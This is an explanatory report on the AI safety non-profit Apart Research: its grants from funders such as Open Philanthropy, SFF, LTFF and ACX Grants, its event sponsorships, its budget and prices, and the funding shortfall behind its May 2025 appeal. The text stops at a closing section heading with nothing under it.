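# Apart Research: its funders and its 2025 fundraising appeal

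## What Apart Research is and who funded it from 2022 to early 2025

Apart Research is a non-profit organisation that recruits people into AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It runs weekend research events that anyone can join, then helps the strongest teams turn their rough results into academic papers. Esben Kran, who had worked as a data scientist and researched brain-computer interfaces, founded it in 2022. Its staff work remotely, but its headquarters are in Copenhagen, according to *Apart Research*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's online database of AI safety organisations. Apart relied mainly on a small number of funders for its running costs, most of them close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

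Participants begin with a sprint, a weekend research hackathon. Teams join online or at a site run by a local group, choose a question within the event's theme, and submit a short report. Established researchers judge the reports, and Apart invites the best teams to the Studio based on their reports, without looking at CVs. Teams spend four weeks in the Studio developing their idea into a research proposal. The next stage is the Lab Fellowship, three to six months of part-time work towards a paper, with the fellows as lead authors. In a funding application from autumn 2024, Apart Research described weekly meetings with fellows, a review at each of four stages, and help with computing costs and conference travel.

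In March 2024, for example, Apart ran the Code Red Hackathon with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR wanted many test tasks, and the 168 participants produced 230 ideas, 108 specifications and 28 working implementations. Ten participants went on to the fellowship. Six months later, they had five research projects under way or finished, and NeurIPS workshops had accepted two of them.

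All these numbers come from Apart Research, and its totals are sometimes hard to reconcile. It counted 13 hackathons and more than 900 participants by mid-2023. In May 2025 it reported 42 sprints and more than 3,500 participants, an average of about 83 per event. By November 2025 it reported 45 hackathons and more than 5,000 participants. The three additional events would have drawn about 1,500 people, so either they were far larger than the earlier ones or Apart had changed what it counted.

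In mid-2023 Kran was Apart's chief executive, and Fazl Barez, then finishing a doctorate, was chief technology officer. By December 2023 Kran was running Apart with Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, a physicist who had worked at METR before it took that name. When Apart appealed for money in May 2025, Hoelscher-Obermaier was research director and Kran had stepped back to adviser. Apart then had the equivalent of eight full-time staff, the same as in the previous autumn.

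Apart had no charitable status of its own in the United States, where most of its funders were. American foundations can give to a registered charity with far less paperwork than to anyone else, and private donors can deduct such gifts from their taxes. So Apart used a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for a project without that status. Its sponsor, Ashgro, also handled accounting and legal support. Apart set aside $47,600 for this in the twelve-month budget of its 2025 appeal, or about 5% of the total. Many small AI safety projects have the same arrangement. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations*, a copy of one funder's grant list, shows Ashgro as the receiving charity for AI Safety Camp, Catalyze Impact and several others. Apart's grants may therefore be listed under Ashgro in records organized by receiving charity.

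### Paying for hackathons, 2022 and 2023

In May 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, awarded Apart its first recorded grant, of $95,000. Apart didn't hold its first hackathon until that November, so the money went into setting up the organisation. FTX went bankrupt the same month, and the Future Fund made no more grants.

Open Philanthropy took over as the main named funder in December 2022. It was the largest funder of AI safety work in this period and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its staff investigate proposals in areas it has chosen and recommend grants, which come mostly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Apart, totalling $130,050, for four hackathons on small projects in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people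 intend).

One public database lists this award as $89,000. The most likely reason is that there were two grants and the database includes only one, which would make the other $41,050. This split is an inference, because Open Philanthropy's page gives only the total. The total of $130,050 is the figure to use.

Four hackathons for $130,050 is about $32,500 each, which looks expensive compared with Apart's later figures. In mid-2023 Apart asked for $50,000 to run five, and in autumn 2024 it estimated that a hackathon cost $2,000 to $12,000. The 2024 range probably excludes most staff time, whereas the mid-2023 request included $35,000 for a project manager.

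Apart made that mid-2023 request on Manifund, a website where projects post public applications and anyone can pledge money. Some donors are regrantors, who receive a budget from Manifund to spend at their own discretion. Manifund approves each grant before paying it, but no committee ranks the applications, so a project's funding depends on how much individual donors choose to give.

Apart raised $10,950 in July 2023, about a fifth of what it wanted. Anton Makiievskyi, a former poker player who volunteered for Manifund, gave $5,000 of his own money, and the regrantor Renan Araujo matched it. The remaining $950 presumably came mostly from Yashvardhan Sharma, the third donor Kran thanked. Much of the case for the grant rested on the experience of Araujo, the only donor who described working with Apart directly. In April 2023 he had run one of its events for about 30 people at Condor Camp,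 a talent programme for Brazilian university students, and one participant had used the resulting project to get into a research fellowship. Araujo thought Apart spared local organisers the hard part, which was finding good questions, speakers and judges. He was less sure of the quality of the research and wanted someone more technical to look at it. Makiievskyi had heard good things about Kran, and Sharma said he was mostly deferring to Araujo.

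The sum could not have paid the project manager. Kran later told the donors that Apart had spent it on hackathons whose partners had not covered the whole cost.

In the same application, Apart mentioned a speculation grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for its operations and partly for the hackathons, but did not give the amount. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn pays for most of the grants SFF recommends. Speculation grants are faster than SFF's main funding round because one of a set of trusted people can commit money without waiting for the round to finish.

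At the end of 2023, Apart went back to Manifund with a much bigger plan. It asked for $164,000 to keep going for six months and another $84,000 to grow, which included hiring two more staff and paying 30 fellows $1,000 each. It raised about $18,000 there, or about 7% of the $248,000 total. Partner organisations were also sponsoring single events by then, but Apart didn't include that money in the request.

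### Larger grants, 2024 and early 2025

ACX Grants gave $59,000 for the same project in February 2024. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs the programme and chooses the grants, with money from private donors and advice from volunteer evaluators. He had meant to exclude AI alignment from the 2024 round, partly because he could not evaluate all the applications in that area. He funded Apart anyway, but said he would stick to his rule against AI alignment projects afterwards.

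Manifund handled the payments for ACX Grants, so the money could be counted twice, once under each name. Longterm Wiki's *Grant 8VuuKW2qgl* (2026) dates the award to 9 February 2024, but an automated check shown beside it identified Manifund as the funder and found no evidence for the exact day. February is consistent with Alexander's announcement, in which he pointed unsuccessful applicants to another programme with a deadline of 18 February.

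The grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is harder to date. LTFF pooled donations from people who wanted to reduce long-term risks and made mostly small grants. In December 2023 Apart was still looking for money from EA Funds, LTFF's parent. By autumn 2024 it was naming LTFF as a source, and in May 2025 it described LTFF's support as more than twelve months old. Together these statements place the grant in roughly the first five months of 2024. Lists that copy EA Funds' data are unlikely to give a more exact date, because EA Funds dates its public grants by quarter. Longterm Wiki, for instance, writes the second quarter of 2023 as "2023-04", which doesn't mean that a grant was paid in April.

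Apart did not state the LTFF amount in its applications. It says its general-support grants ranged from $90,000 to $400,000 each. The largest grant with a known amount is $294,000, so if the top of that range is right, at least one larger grant has no published amount. That grant may have come from LTFF, though one that size would have been very unusual for the fund. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported that LTFF paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants over those eleven months, an average of about $38,000.

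Their report also explains how the fund chose its grants. One fund manager, the primary investigator, examined an application in detail, and colleagues then voted. The fund tended to approve a grant when one manager was very enthusiastic and the others were lukewarm, on the theory that backing one person's strong conviction produces more big successes than backing mild agreement. The fund approved a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, another project under Ashgro, in this way, although two of the managers who studied it were unconvinced. The fund accepted 19.3% of all applications, or 23.7% of those that survived a first screening. It has since closed, and a Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

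Even less is public about funding from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies. Apart listed it as a funder in autumn 2024. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, the page for its AI safety programme, lists Apart as a grantee but gives no amount or date. The programme's grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000. Foresight's staff screen proposals and send the strong ones to technical advisers. The programme covers overheads only up to 10% of direct research costs, so a grant on those terms would have added little to Apart's general budget.

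In 2024, SFF made the largest grant with a known amount, $294,000 in general support, which Apart could spend on anything, including salaries. SFF's main rounds use a method called the S-Process. Several recommenders study the applications separately, and each estimates how valuable each additional slice of money would be to each applicant. Funders decide how much weight to give each recommender, and software then calculates a proposed split of the money. Much as at LTFF, an applicant can do well with one or two strong advocates.

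In January 2025, Open Philanthropy gave Apart another grant, of $161,280, for monthly hackathons. If that covered a full year, it came to $13,440 per event, well under half the 2022 cost per event. The grant was small for Open Philanthropy. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a table of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists its 2025 giving as $400 million across 226 grants, an average of nearly $1.8 million. The same table lists SFF at $35 million and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) at $10 million.

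AISTOF also supported Apart at some point between May 2024 and May 2025. It pools money from several donors to fund opportunities quickly as they appear, and it does not take open applications. Neither the amount nor the purpose of its grant to Apart is public.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $95,000 | Setting up the organisation |
| December 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $130,050 (two grants) | Four hackathons |
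| 2023, by mid-year | SFF (speculation grant) | Not stated | Operations, partly hackathons |
| July 2023 | Manifund donors | $10,950 | Five hackathons |
| December 2023 | Manifund donors | About $18,000 | Expansion |
| February 2024 | ACX Grants | $59,000 | Apart's work with new researchers |
| Probably January to May 2024 | LTFF | Not stated | Not stated |
| By autumn 2024 | Foresight Institute | Not stated | Not stated |
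| 2024 | SFF | $294,000 | General support |
| May 2024 to May 2025 | AISTOF | Not stated | Not stated |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $161,280 | Monthly hackathons |

### Testing the ledger against Apart's totals

The amounts in the table add up to about $768,000, already more than the $619,921 listed as "total funding raised" in Longterm Wiki's entry on Apart. The $619,921 is the closing figure of the 2025 appeal, not a lifetime total.

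In May 2025, Apart said it had raised approximately $680,000 in the previous twelve months from SFF, AISTOF and Open Philanthropy, without saying how much came from each. SFF's grant of $294,000 and Open Philanthropy's of $161,280 total $455,280. If both fall within those twelve months, about $225,000 remains, and AISTOF is the most likely source. A grant of that size would be plausible for a fund that gave away $10 million in 2025. But the remainder could also include a second, unlisted grant from SFF or Open Philanthropy, and the $680,000 figure is approximate.

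The SFF grant is the least certain part of this sum, because it is dated only to 2024 and the twelve months began well into that year. In its autumn 2024 application, Apart reported raising over $500,000 in the previous twelve months from sources "including LTFF, Foresight Institute, and ACX Grants". SFF's $294,000 would probably have been the largest grant of that year, or close to it, so Apart would likely have named SFF if the money had already arrived. The omission suggests that it came later, within the twelve months covered by the May 2025 statement.

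On that reading, the two totals include little of the same money, and Apart raised roughly $1.2 million between late 2023 and May 2025. The earlier total is less well documented. ACX Grants and the Manifund donors of December 2023 account for about $77,000 of it, which leaves more than $420,000 from LTFF, Foresight and any other funders Apart did not name. If Apart also counted the SFF grant in the earlier total, the unexplained part would shrink to about $130,000. The two twelve-month periods overlapped by several months, so a grant that arrived in the summer of 2024 could properly appear in both totals.

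## Event sponsorship, restricted grants and the yearly budget

Other organisations paid for sprints on subjects they chose, and that money is not in the ledger of grants. Apart Research offers partners a hackathon, a fellowship or both on a topic they care about. The partner supplies some mix of money, prizes, computing credit, speakers, mentors and judges, while Apart finds the participants and runs the weekend. In return, the partner gets research on its question and can see possible recruits at work.

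At the end of 2023, Apart Research put these sponsorships and contracts at $1,000 to $20,000 each. Its sponsors by then included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Entrepreneur First, which backs new companies. A year later, its sponsors also included METR and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Apart did not say how much each sponsor paid.

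### What partners paid for and what they got

The event with METR in March 2024 is the best documented. METR's test tasks were meant to show whether an AI model could copy itself or do research without human help. One example task was to build a system that watches a chip seller's website and sends an alert when stock arrives. According to Apart Research's *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon*, METR paid participants $20 for a good idea and $200 for a good written specification. For a finished, tested implementation, it paid three times what a professional would charge to do the task, plus a bonus, so a ten-hour software task could bring in up to $4,500.

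METR would have paid about $152,000 if it had bought everything the participants produced, including $4,500 for each implementation. It probably paid far less, because it paid only for high-quality work. These payments went to participants. METR also sponsored Apart, so it may have paid Apart a separate fee.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, opened the event, and her staff held office hours during the weekend. Participants had to sign an agreement to keep their tasks out of language models' training data, according to Safe AI Lausanne, which ran a local site. A model that has seen a task in training can pass it without having the skill the task is meant to test. Apart says that Sami Jawhar joined METR's technical staff largely because of a project from the event.

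In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, was preparing a report on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, and it needed examples of things going wrong. It offered authorship to hackathon participants whose demonstrations fitted the report, who would join more than 35 co-authors, according to Lausanne AI Alignment's *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL*. CAIF's research director, Lewis Hammond, gave the opening talk and discussed projects with teams on both days. More than 150 people signed up and submitted 21 projects, two of which contributed to the report. The finished report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), credits the hackathon as a source of its case studies. Apart described its work for CAIF as partly a contract but did not state the fee.

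CAIF sponsored a second event in September 2024, with a prize pool of $2,000. It was a warm-up for a contest at the NeurIPS conference, and some of the teams that met at the event later entered the contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* mentions $33,000 in computing support, but that went to the contestants and was not income for Apart.

Some partners wanted people to try their products. Goodfire makes Ember, a tool that lets programmers find patterns of activity inside a language model that match ideas such as "conciseness", then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Apart lists a test of Goodfire's tools among its partner projects, again without giving a sum. Straumli AI, which builds tools for AI auditors and regulators, funded the prizes for a governance sprint. It also gave a talk on its work through Apart and invited organisations that might use such tools to contact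 it. Kran disclosed the donation in a comment on Straumli AI's *Towards AI Safety Infrastructure* and said that none of it went to him or to Apart.

Lambda, which rents out computing power for AI, gave credit instead of cash. In May 2025, Apart Research said that every team received $5,000 in credit. In December 2024, Lambda had announced grants of up to $5,000 in credit for hundreds of researchers, so Apart's teams probably got a standard offer. "Every team" probably meant teams in the Lab Fellowship, since by November 2025 Apart was giving hackathon teams $400 of credit each and fellows more than $5,000.

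Later events had several sponsors at once. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) describes an April 2026 event with four tracks, each with a different sponsor. Sentinel Bio, for example, sponsored the track on the security of machines that print DNA. The sponsors also supplied mentors and judges, and prizes totaled $6,000.

### Why this income did not pay the core team

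Much of the money did not go toward Apart's payroll. Bounties and prizes went to participants, and computing credit pays only for computing. When a partner paid Apart a fee, it had to cover the event's costs first, and in 2023 some fees were too small even for that. A $20,000 sponsorship with no event costs would have covered about eight days of Apart's 2025 budget, and one every month would have covered a quarter of the year.

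Research grants were larger but similarly restricted. During the 2025 appeal, Apart said it received enough restricted funding for specific research projects, and that such funding was generous and fairly easy to find. As examples of funders that offer it, Apart named OpenAI's non-profit, the Foresight Institute and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Apart did not publish a list of its restricted grants, so readers cannot check how much it received or from whom.

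A restricted grant typically pays for the computing, travel and working time that one project needs. It doesn't pay someone to organise next month's sprint or manage a different team. Some funders allow a share for overheads, but that share can be small, as with Foresight's limit of 10%.

Apart's fellowship pays no stipend by default, but its staff help fellows apply for outside money. In a partnered fellowship, another organisation sets the research question and provides mentors for about 16 weeks, while Apart handles recruitment and project management. The first partnered fellowship secured more than $70,000 for its research teams, according to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*. In 2025 another team won £60,000 from the UK AI Security Institute with Apart's help. Apart Research noted in autumn 2024 that grants like these can bring the direct cost of a fellow close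 to zero, but Apart still needs other funding to pay the staff who help win them.

Apart depended on general support to pay those salaries, and it said that such support for field-building came mostly from Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF. In early 2025 it had fewer options than this suggests, because Open Philanthropy had tied its January grant to monthly hackathons and LTFF had given its money more than a year earlier. Only SFF is known to have made a recent grant that Apart could spend on anything.

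### The twelve-month budget

In May 2025 Apart asked for $954,800 to run for twelve months, or about $79,600 a month.

| Item | Year | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, eight full-time posts | $691,200 | $57,600 |
| Travel, conferences, meals and accommodation | $102,000 | $8,500 |
| Other programme costs | $54,000 | $4,500 |
| Overheads, including software and office rent | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| Fiscal sponsorship | $47,600 | $3,967 |
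| Total | $954,800 | $79,567 |

Staff made up 72% of the total, at an average of $86,400 a post. If that figure includes payroll taxes and benefits, as staff budgets usually do, the average salary was lower. The posts covered managing research projects, engineering, and running the sprints and the organisation. Apart gave no salaries for individual posts, but the average is within the range it expected in November 2025 to pay new hires, from about $80,000 for a communications specialist to $90,000 for a research project manager and $100,000 for an engineer.

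It was much more than Apart budgeted at the end of 2023, when it set aside $44,000 for two extra people for six months, or $44,000 a year each. But the 2025 budget was lower per month than the one from autumn 2024, when Apart asked for $452,000 for four months, or $113,000 a month, with the same eight posts. That request included a $39,000 reserve, money for contractors and advisers, and plans to grow. Without the reserve it came to about $103,000 a month, so Apart had already cut its monthly costs by more than a fifth before it asked the public for help.

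Travel was the largest cost after staff. The $102,000 travel line covered Apart's team and fellows presenting their work, but the full travel bill was higher because the $54,000 for other programme costs also included some conference travel for fellows. Prizes and computing had no lines of their own, although Apart had budgeted for prizes in 2023 and for computing in 2024. Sponsors had probably taken over most of those costs. If so, sponsorship helped the general budget mainly by keeping those costs out of it.

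### What a donation was supposed to buy

Apart also told donors that $50,000 would pay for three sprints, $200 for three participants, $5,000 for one fellow and $100,000 for four peer-reviewed papers. That works out to about $16,700 per sprint, $67 per participant and $25,000 per paper.

The first two prices agree only if each sprint draws 250 people. Apart claimed more than 200 participants a month, which is consistent with the rise in its total from 2,100 in autumn 2024 to 3,500 in May 2025, or about 200 a month. With one sprint a month, each participant would have cost $83, reasonably close to $67. But Apart's count of sprints rose from "20+" to 42 over the same period, so it probably held more than one a month, with fewer people at each and a higher cost per person. At its average of 83 people per event since 2022, each participant costs about $200, three times the advertised price.

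Attendance caught up later. Kamil, Apart's head of operations, wrote in *AIxBio Hackathon* that Apart had passed 55 events and 7,000 participants by spring 2026. That works out to an average of roughly 270 people per event after May 2025.

In 2023, the same $50,000 would have paid for five sprints instead of three. Apart Research then budgeted $10,000 for each event: $7,000 for a project manager, $2,000 for prizes and $1,000 for everything else. The 2025 price was two-thirds higher, even though sponsors were by then covering many of the prizes. Larger events offset the increase. Based on attendance at the time, the 2023 price was about $145 per participant.

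The prices for fellows and papers are largely the same cost counted in two ways. Apart had supported 105 fellows and published 22 papers, or nearly five fellows per paper. Five fellows at $5,000 each cost $25,000, the price of a paper. The figures from autumn 2024 are less consistent. Apart then put direct costs at $3,303 per fellow and $7,266 per paper, but it had 35 fellows working on 11 projects, so the fellows alone would have cost about $10,500 per paper even if every project led to one.

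Apart did not say in May 2025 whether its prices included staff time, but they must have, because the planned work at those prices comes to far more than the budget for programme costs. Twelve sprints at the advertised price come to $200,000, and the 10 to 15 papers that Apart planned for the year would add $250,000 to $375,000. The whole budget for programme costs was $156,000, most of it for travel.

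The prices did not cover all the staff time, though. Sprints and papers together come to $450,000 to $575,000, or 47% to 60% of the budget. If sprints cost $200,000 and everything else went towards papers, each paper would cost $50,000 to $75,000. This is an upper limit, because it counts the Studio, administration and helping people into jobs as paper costs. But Apart said its staff spent most of their hours on the Studio and the Lab, so the full cost of a paper was probably well above $25,000.

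| Date | One sprint | One participant | One fellow | One paper | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | $10,000 | About $145 | Not stated | Not stated | Included |
| Autumn 2024 | $2,000 to $12,000 | From $30 | $3,303 | $7,266 | Some included for papers, otherwise unclear |
| May 2025 | $16,667 | $67 | $5,000 | $25,000 | Partly included, judging by the budget |
| November 2025 | $12,500 | About $42 | $5,000 | Not stated | Included for fellows |

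In November 2025, Apart repeated its $5,000 price for a fellow and said that this included support from the core team. It also said that adding one more person to an existing group cost much less than the average, because the staff and systems were already in place. In May, Apart could not assume that it would keep its staff, so a $200 gift could bring in three more participants only if other donors had paid for the people who ran the sprint.

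## Why the money ran short and what the appeal asked for

Apart Research launched its appeal on 25 May 2025. On Manifund, it wrote that its money would run out in June and its work would stop. Without enough donations, it said, it would have to disband a team that had taken two and a half years to build, and the field would lose a route into AI safety for technical people around the world and an efficient way to try out new research questions. As evidence that the route worked, Apart cited 26 placements at more than 20 organisations. Two of its papers had also won speaking slots at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, which gave them to 1.8% of accepted papers.

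Donors could give through Apart's website, Manifund or Every.org, a general donation site. Manifund treated gifts as pledges and would return the money if they totaled less than $10,000 or if it did not approve the project. In the first few days, ten people pledged a total of $346, in amounts from $10 to $60. At that average, Apart would have needed nearly 290 donors to reach the $10,000 minimum.

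Apart set four milestones on the way to a full year's budget:

| Amount raised | What it would keep going |
|---|---|
| $120,000 | Apart's place in the field and its software for recruitment and research, with cuts to staff and all programmes |
| $238,700 | Research and events for three months |
| $477,400 | Research and events until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | Research and events into 2026 |

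The top three amounts are a quarter, half and all of the yearly budget. The $120,000 would have covered only about six weeks at that rate, so Apart would have had to lay off most of its staff to make it last. At the budget's average cost per post, it would have paid two people for about eight months and left nothing for other costs. A donor who saw only the goal of nearly $1 million could have missed that a quarter of it would keep the research and events running until about the end of September.

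### The question on the forum

On 28 May, Eevee asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why Apart was suddenly in dire need of money. She had taken part in one of its hackathons and donated about $300 the previous December. She wanted to know whether a major funder had withdrawn, why Apart had no reserve, and whether it had grown to eight staff before it had the savings to support them. She said she was not criticising Apart, and thought donors could help it better if they knew what had gone wrong.

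Apart Research gave a long answer in the same thread, probably written by Esben Kran. The phrase "Jason, our team, and I" rules out Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who had run Apart with Kran, and the writer expressed confidence that "the team will pull through", as an adviser might. Kran had also spoken for Apart on the forum before. Around the time of the campaign he became chairman of the board and interim chief executive, and Apart Research said his main task was to find a permanent replacement.

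### The refusal from LTFF

The shortfall began when the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) turned down Apart's application for another grant. Apart had felt confident of getting it because it thought it had done more with the previous one than LTFF expected. According to Apart, the fund manager who investigated the application rated it second among all the applications that manager was handling, and LTFF refused only because it was short of money and the grant was too large.

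LTFF's statements support part of this. Linch, calebp and Habryka wrote in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* (December 2024) that there were many more good projects than a year earlier, while funding for many of them had become scarcer and less flexible. They planned to use the new round to reset the standard for applications. For a time LTFF could not make any grant that ran past 31 August 2025, so it could not have promised Apart a full year of support. Calebp announced in February that the fund had just lifted this limit.

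The size of the request also makes the refusal plausible. Half of Apart's yearly budget would have used up about a month of LTFF's grantmaking at its 2023 and early 2024 rate. But Apart did not say how much it had asked for, or whether it could have received a smaller grant instead. LTFF mostly made small grants, so it did not have to refuse a large request outright.

The ranking is harder to interpret because Apart did not say how many applications the manager was handling, and second out of five would mean much less than second out of fifty. Other managers also voted, and their opinion of Apart is not public. Linch and colleagues named field-building among the work they wanted to support and said they often funded event organisers, so field-building itself was not an obstacle.

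LTFF closed in 2026 with about $3.7 million left. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers gave reasons other than a lack of money: the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and some of the grants they liked best created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. LTFF may still have been short of money in early 2025, because donations could have arrived later. The leftover money suggests that the shortage was temporary, but that would have been little help to an organisation with a month's money.

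### What Open Philanthropy did

Apart's second explanation was that Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart had hoped. Apart thought the funder's staff had engaged little with its applications over the years, and that it had been unlucky in how deeply the applications were reviewed. It usually learned of funders' doubts after they had decided, too late to answer them. Apart did not say what the doubts were.

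The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group, had apparently just gone bankrupt. One commenter in the thread asked whether the same thing had happened to Apart, with Open Philanthropy withdrawing its funding and other funders getting scared and following. The commenter marked this as unconfirmed. Another guessed that Open Philanthropy was moving its money away from people at the start of their careers.

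Apart denied that Open Philanthropy had pulled any funding. It said a few smaller grants from Open Philanthropy had been pivotal, but it found the lack of support for its growth "somewhat hard to decipher". The grant record supports the denial. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*, which copies Open Philanthropy's entry, dates the grant for monthly hackathons to January 2025, four months before the appeal. The grant made up about 24% of what Apart said it had raised in the previous twelve months, so Open Philanthropy was a minority funder.

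But if the January grant was meant to pay for a year of hackathons, about half of it should have been left at the deadline at the end of June. Apart nevertheless warned that all its work would stop, and its plan for the $120,000 milestone included cuts to every programme. Apart did not explain this, but the grant may have covered a shorter period, or Apart may have been unable to run the hackathons without staff paid by other funders.

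Open Philanthropy, unlike LTFF, does not seem to have been short of money. Its main donors give through the foundation Good Ventures, which had decided to leave some causes. In a follow-up to *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees but said Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its giving through Open Philanthropy. It could therefore have afforded a larger grant to Apart. Either its staff thought a small grant was right, or they had too little time to look closely, as Apart suggested when it complained of a shortage of grantmakers.

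Neither LTFF nor Open Philanthropy is known to have commented publicly on Apart's applications. The reasons for their decisions therefore rest on Apart's word.

### Late replies and early growth

Apart blamed the last-minute launch largely on funders who took a long time to reply. Kran already knew that a decision might come late. In 2023 LTFF had reported a median response time of 29 days but a mean of 54, and he asked the fund about the gap, pointing out that some applicants must be waiting far longer than most.

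LTFF promised decisions by 31 March 2025 for the round that Linch and colleagues announced, and it planned to include most of the promising applications it already held. If Apart's application was among them and LTFF kept to its timetable, Apart had eight weeks between the refusal and the appeal. The writer conceded that Apart could have launched earlier but called this "a minor point". That is hard to accept, because Apart had to raise about $6,800 a day, starting from zero, to reach the three-month milestone by the end of June.

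Apart partly agreed with Eevee about hiring. Its funding had risen from 2022 to 2024, and it had planned its growth on the assumption that the rise would continue, but it did not in 2025. The writer thought it might have been better to stay at the size of mid-2024 for longer, though the speed of AI progress had been a reason to grow. At the end of 2023, Apart said it had had the equivalent of two full-time staff for much of that year and now had four. By autumn 2024 it had eight.

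The writer also said that Apart had grown by no more than 50% from the previous year's budget. The published figures fit this, since the $954,800 Apart wanted is about 40% more than the $680,000 it had raised in the past twelve months. However, that compares a planned budget with income, and Apart did not publish what it had spent.

The same figures probably explain the missing reserve, which the answer did not address directly. At the rate of spending in the 2025 budget, $680,000 lasts eight and a half months. Apart had the same number of staff from autumn 2024 onwards, so it may well have been spending faster than it was raising. The reserve it requested in autumn 2024 would have covered only about two weeks of the 2025 budget. In another earlier appeal, Apart asked forum readers to fund extras, such as a better website for $7,000 to $25,000 and sending more fellows to conferences for $20,000.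 One argument for the website was that it would attract institutional funders. Apart seems to have expected foundations to cover its basic costs and to have used public appeals for improvements.

### The mistakes Apart admitted, and a gap in its account

The writer listed lessons for other fundraisers and thought the most important one for the crisis was to keep track of shortfalls at the foundations Apart relied on. LTFF had described the tighter conditions on the same forum five months before the appeal, so Apart could have avoided this mistake. Apart had also expected AI safety funding to grow as AI became more capable, and had treated good results on past grants as a sign that it would get new ones.

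Apart also made mistakes that affected how funders saw it. Its people were rarely in San Francisco or London, where they could have answered grantmakers' questions in person. It told its participants and partners about its work but neglected the wider effective altruism and AI safety communities. It underestimated how much personal stories mattered in applications, some of which allowed only 200 words. As a result, the writer thought, people wrongly saw Apart as a scheme for undergraduates that only ran hackathons. He estimated that 30% to 40% of sprint participants were mid-career technical people, but said he would need to check the number.

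Apart had also been slow to look for donors outside AI safety. The writer said this usually takes two years and was certain it would be possible by 2026. He concluded that "we've acted as well as we could", which seems inconsistent with the problems listed.

A larger gap in the account is that it doesn't explain why Apart's earlier funders didn't repeat their grants. LTFF gave none of the $680,000 that Apart raised in the year before the appeal, so its refusal explains only why new money didn't come. If the whole January grant from Open Philanthropy falls within that sum, SFF and AISTOF gave the other $519,000 or so, more than three-quarters of the total. The same amount again would have kept Apart going for six months.

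The answer never mentions AISTOF, and it mentions SFF only as a funder that Apart depended on and had received a good grant from in 2024. It doesn't say whether Apart had asked either of them for more. AISTOF doesn't take open applications, so Apart may have had no way to ask. SFF's money may have been due too late. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) reported in September that SFF had allocated $34.33 million that year, about $29 million of it to AI, so the shortage at LTFF did not extend to every funder on Apart's list.

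### Too few funders, or a judgement on the work?

Apart presented its trouble as typical of AI safety. The writer said that other organisations relied just as heavily on a few funders and faced the same sudden drops in income, but that only a small circle knew about it. He did not name the organisations. Besides Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF, only a few newer donors gave general support for field-building, and people with connections in the San Francisco Bay Area could reach them most easily. Meanwhile, cuts to American science funding had led more researchers to turn to private foundations for money.

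This seems broadly right for 2025, and it shows the limits of Apart's claim on Manifund to have "diversified our funding drastically". Apart's dozens of sponsorships did little to pay its salaries. LTFF's supporters also thought similar funders were scarce. *Less concerned about PR risks than most funders*, written from inside the fund, argues that LTFF deserved donations because hardly any other organisation did the same work.

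The three funders were not fully independent of each other either. Open Philanthropy lists a $602,000 grant for the 2025 operating expenses of EA Funds, LTFF's parent. A grant for operating expenses doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy influenced LTFF's decision on Apart.

Apart's writer partly blamed this on Dustin Moskovitz having supported AI safety so early that people in the field grew complacent and accepted that a project should close if Open Philanthropy did not fund it. Charities in other fields spend years courting rich donors and employ large fundraising teams. Some fundraisers earn $1.2 million a year because they bring in much more. Still, he considered AI safety funders faster and more helpful than some big foundations, which could take a year to reply and give no feedback.

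He also argued that a refusal is weak evidence of an idea's quality. Forty of the 60 investors whom Amazon approached early on turned it down, and funders repeatedly rejected Katalin Karikó, whose research later made mRNA vaccines possible. Examples like these are easy to find because people remember the rejected projects that succeeded and forget those that deserved to fail. Amazon could also survive 40 refusals because it had 20 other investors to ask, while Apart had about three.

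A commenter who knew something about CAIP's case took the opposite view, saying that several funders who were happy to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered supporting CAIP and decided against it for "actual reasons" of their own. The commenter did not know whether this applied to Apart, but it could. Apart itself reported that funders had raised doubts about its work, and its Manifund application listed diminishing returns on novelty from its hackathons as a risk. A grantmaker with that worry might reasonably fund monthly events but not a bigger organisation.

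Arkose, another field-building non-profit, used one-on-one calls to bring experienced machine learning professionals into AI safety. It closed in mid-2025 for lack of funding. The closure is consistent with Apart's claim that general support was scarce, but equally consistent with funders having come to doubt this kind of work. One commenter on the closure thought Arkose had been doing a good job and that nobody else filled its niche. The commenter accepted that funders have good reasons not to explain every refusal, but regretted that outsiders could learn so little about why they had said no.

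## Who gave, what they said and how the campaign ended

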